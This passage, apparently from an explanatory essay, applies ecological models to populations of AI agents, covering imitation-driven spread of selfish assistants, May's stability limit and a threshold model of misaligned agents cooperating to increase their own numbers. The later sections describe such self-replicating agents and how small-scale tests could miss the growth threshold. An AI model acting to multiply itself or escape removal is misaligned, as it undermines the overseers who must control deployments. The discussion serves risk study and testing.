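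At all 12 resting points found, both groups were in the same market, which was the batch market in six cases and the continuous market in the other six. In the setting with the most background traders, the only resting point was in the batch market. So the analysis gives a fairly firm forecast that the two groups will end up together, but which market they end up in often depends on where they start. The traders used simple rules with random pricing, and cleverer traders might behave differently.

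### AI assistants whose users copy one another

People who use AI assistants may copy the settings of someone who is doing well. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 such users. Each user had an assistant based on one of three small models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and told it to act either selfishly or for the good of the group.

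Each model wrote a strategy in plain English and then turned it into a short program. The program, rather than the model, chose each move, which made games with hundreds of players practical. A developer could also read the strategy before using it. The programs played 20-round games in groups of 4 or 64, and received only the number of players who had cooperated in the previous round.

After several games, each user compared results with another user chosen at random. The chance of copying that user's model and instruction was

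1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

where Δ is how much more the other user had earned, on a scale from 0 to 1. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance, so users often copied someone who had done no better. Between two types, the more successful one still tends to grow, as in the replicator equation, but with far more noise.

In the larger groups, selfish assistants came to dominate and the users as a whole did badly. The payoffs in one of the games suggest why. Each player has one point to keep or contribute, and the game doubles all contributions and divides them equally among the players. Everyone gets 2 points if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. In a group of four, a contributor gets back 0.5 points from its own contribution, so it loses 0.5 by contributing. In a group of 64, it gets back only 0.03, so it loses 0.97.

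*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports a more hopeful result, in which a bias towards cooperation survived selection in a population of 12. Its agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game for two players, so the number of agents may not explain the difference. Chance also has a large effect in a population this small. A newcomer exactly as good as the 11 others has a 1 in 12 chance of eventually replacing them all.

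Willis and colleagues call their analysis "structural rather than predictive". It identifies the mixes that imitation leads to, but not how long real users would take to reach them. It also assumes that people choose their assistants based on results, whereas many will choose based on price or habit.

### Whether a population of many types can be stable

All these calculations solve for an equilibrium, but a population stays near one only if it recovers from small disturbances. Robert May argued in *Will a Large Complex System Be Stable?* (1972) that, other things being equal, ecosystems with more species should be less stable, contrary to what ecologists had widely assumed.

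May imagined S species at a resting point. Each species limits its own growth with strength d. Any species affects any other with probability C, and the strengths of these effects are random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. When S is large, the resting point is almost certainly stable if

σ × √(SC) < d

and almost certainly unstable if the left side is larger. Each species feels about SC random effects from the others. Some help it and some hurt it, so their combined size grows with the square root of their number. The population is stable if self-limitation is strong enough to outweigh them.

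Suppose d is 1, and σ and C are both 0.3. With 20 types of agent, the left side is 0.73, so the mix is stable. The limit is about 37 types. With 50 types, the left side is 1.16, so a small disturbance will grow. The population will then move to some other mix, perhaps without some of the types, though it won't necessarily collapse.

The main objection is that real interactions aren't random. If wolves gain from deer, deer lose from wolves, so the two effects in a pair tend to have opposite signs. This is stabilising, because extra deer feed extra wolves, which then reduce the number of deer. Stefano Allesina and Si Tang extended May's analysis to such cases in 2012. If ρ is the correlation between the two effects in a pair, the condition becomes

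σ × √(SC) × (1 + ρ) < d

For predators and prey whose effects on each other follow a normal distribution, ρ is about −0.64, and the limit in the example rises from 37 types to about 280. If the two effects in each pair are equal, as they are for agents sharing a road, ρ is 1 and the limit falls to about nine. A forecaster who knows only how many types there are and how strongly they interact can therefore be wrong about the limit by a factor of 30.

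AI agents also depart from randomness because types that run on the same underlying model may affect others in similar ways. Fifty products built on five models could behave more like five types than fifty. Existing populations aren't random draws either, since unstable combinations have already lost some of their members. May's condition is still a useful warning that adding types, or connecting them more closely, can destabilise a stable population. Under the same condition, an operator could restore stability by limiting the numbers of each type more strictly, which raises d. In the example with 50 types, raising d from 1 to 1.2 would be enough.

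### When a population can grow by itself

Shares don't measure the total number of agents. *Ecology of AI Agents*, an October 2026 paper by Erin Crawley and Hidenori Tanaka, models a population of misaligned agents that try to increase their numbers. Crawley and Tanaka ask whether such a population could be too small to grow at first but large enough to grow later, without any agent becoming more capable.

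Some animal populations have thresholds of this kind. In 1932 the ecologists W. C. Allee and E. S. Bowen reported that goldfish in water containing toxic silver survived longer in groups than alone. Ecologists call this benefit of numbers an Allee effect, and they call it "strong" if populations below some size shrink and those above it grow.

In the model, N agents work together on an attempt to add members, which takes an average time τ. The attempt succeeds with probability p(N), and a success adds κ new agents for each existing one. Over the same period, the population loses a fraction μ of its members. On average, it changes at the rate

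dN/dt = N × [κp(N) − μ] / τ

The population grows when the bracket is positive, which happens when p(N) is greater than μ/κ. If the agents worked separately, each agent's chance of success would not depend on the number of others. The population would then grow at every size or shrink at every size, with no threshold.

Cooperation makes p rise with N. Crawley and Tanaka assume that agents share out the work and pool what they find, and that each doubling of the population reduces the chance of failure by the same proportion. If tests with R agents give a success probability of p(R), then

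1 − p(N) = [1 − p(R)] × (N/R)^(−β)

where β measures the gain from cooperation. At the threshold, p(N) equals μ/κ. Substituting this and rearranging gives

(N/R)^β = [1 − p(R)] / [1 − μ/κ]

N = R × {[1 − p(R)] / [1 − μ/κ]}^(1/β)

In their example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds a success probability of 10%, but growth requires 20%. With β at 0.035, the threshold is 16 × (0.9/0.8)^(1/0.035), or about 463 agents. The table shows how the population would change on average if κ were 1 and μ were 0.2.

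| Agents | Chance of success | Change in each period |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10.0% | −10.0% |
| 100 | 15.6% | −4.4% |
| 463 | 20.0% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 22.1% | +2.1% |
| 10,000 | 28.2% | +8.2% |

The laboratory would see a shrinking population and might conclude that the model was safe at any scale. Doubling the test to 32 agents would raise the success rate only from 10% to about 12%. Detecting that difference at two standard deviations would take about 1,700 attempts at each population size, so a short test could easily miss the trend.

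### How firm the threshold is

The figure of 463 comes from invented inputs, and modest changes to them move it a long way:

| Change to the example | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 463 |
| β of 0.069 | 88 |
| β of 0.025 | about 1,780 |
| Losses a fifth higher | about 2,000 |
| Useful work grows more slowly than the number of agents (as N to the power 0.72) | 1,714 |
| Coordination breaks down in large groups | Growth only between 761 and 2,610 |

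The two alternative values of β are the lowest and highest that Crawley and Tanaka obtained from a computer-security benchmark, which OpenAI had run with 1, 4 and 16 agents. The benchmark doesn't test whether agents can increase their own numbers. Many other curves would fit the three points, and some would give very different results for 1,000 agents.

The equation assumes that nothing the population needs becomes scarce, so κ stays constant as N grows. A large enough population would run short of computing power, and its growth would slow or stop. The equation also assumes that the mix of agents stays the same and that each agent has the same chance of being lost at any population size. Large populations may be easier to notice and shut down, in which case that chance would rise with N and the threshold could be higher or disappear. Because the equation describes averages, chance events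 could carry a population of 300 past the threshold or shrink a population of 600.

No data show that present systems are near such a threshold, and Crawley and Tanaka say that their model doesn't establish this either. They do point to a gap in testing. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, but its published results on security-related tasks cover groups of at most 16. These are different tasks, so the gap doesn't show that the large deployment was dangerous.

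They recommend gradually increasing the number of agents in controlled conditions and measuring the success rate at each step. Developers would have to repeat this for every new model, because more capable agents or better cooperation would lower the threshold. Bejjani and colleagues' simulated world also gives some reason to test at scale. Certain behaviours evolved there only when the map and population were large enough, and they appeared more consistently at larger scales. However, the researchers enlarged the map and the population together, so it is hard to tell which mattered more.

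### Warning signs and dates

A population that is close to losing one of its types may recover more slowly from small disturbances. In the example of exploiters and ordinary agents, a small departure from the balance shrinks at the rate 5x(1 − x), where x is the exploiters' share at the balance. When a rare exploiter earns 4, x is 0.4 and the departure halves in 0.6 units of time. If ordinary agents gradually become harder to exploit until a rare exploiter earns only 2.2, x falls to 0.04 and halving takes 3.6 units. Someone who watched only for sudden changes in the shares would miss this slower recovery.

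Kohli's fragility index is meant to give a similar early warning for markets. For the total number of agents, the equivalent warning would be a rate of decline that shrinks as the tested population grows. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, the rate falls from 10% with 16 agents to 4.4% with 100.

Such signs work only if conditions change gradually. If an update cuts a rare exploiter's earnings from 4 to 1 in one day, the population skips the stage in which its recovery would have slowed.

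Even with accurate measurements, these methods can rarely predict when a change will happen. In the simulated market of Scholl and colleagues, individual runs depended mostly on luck, so knowing the balance point was little help in predicting where the market would be in a given year. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, a population below the threshold shrinks on average. It will normally cross the threshold only if people deploy more agents, release more capable ones or relax the controls that remove them, and the growth equation can't predict when anyone will do that.
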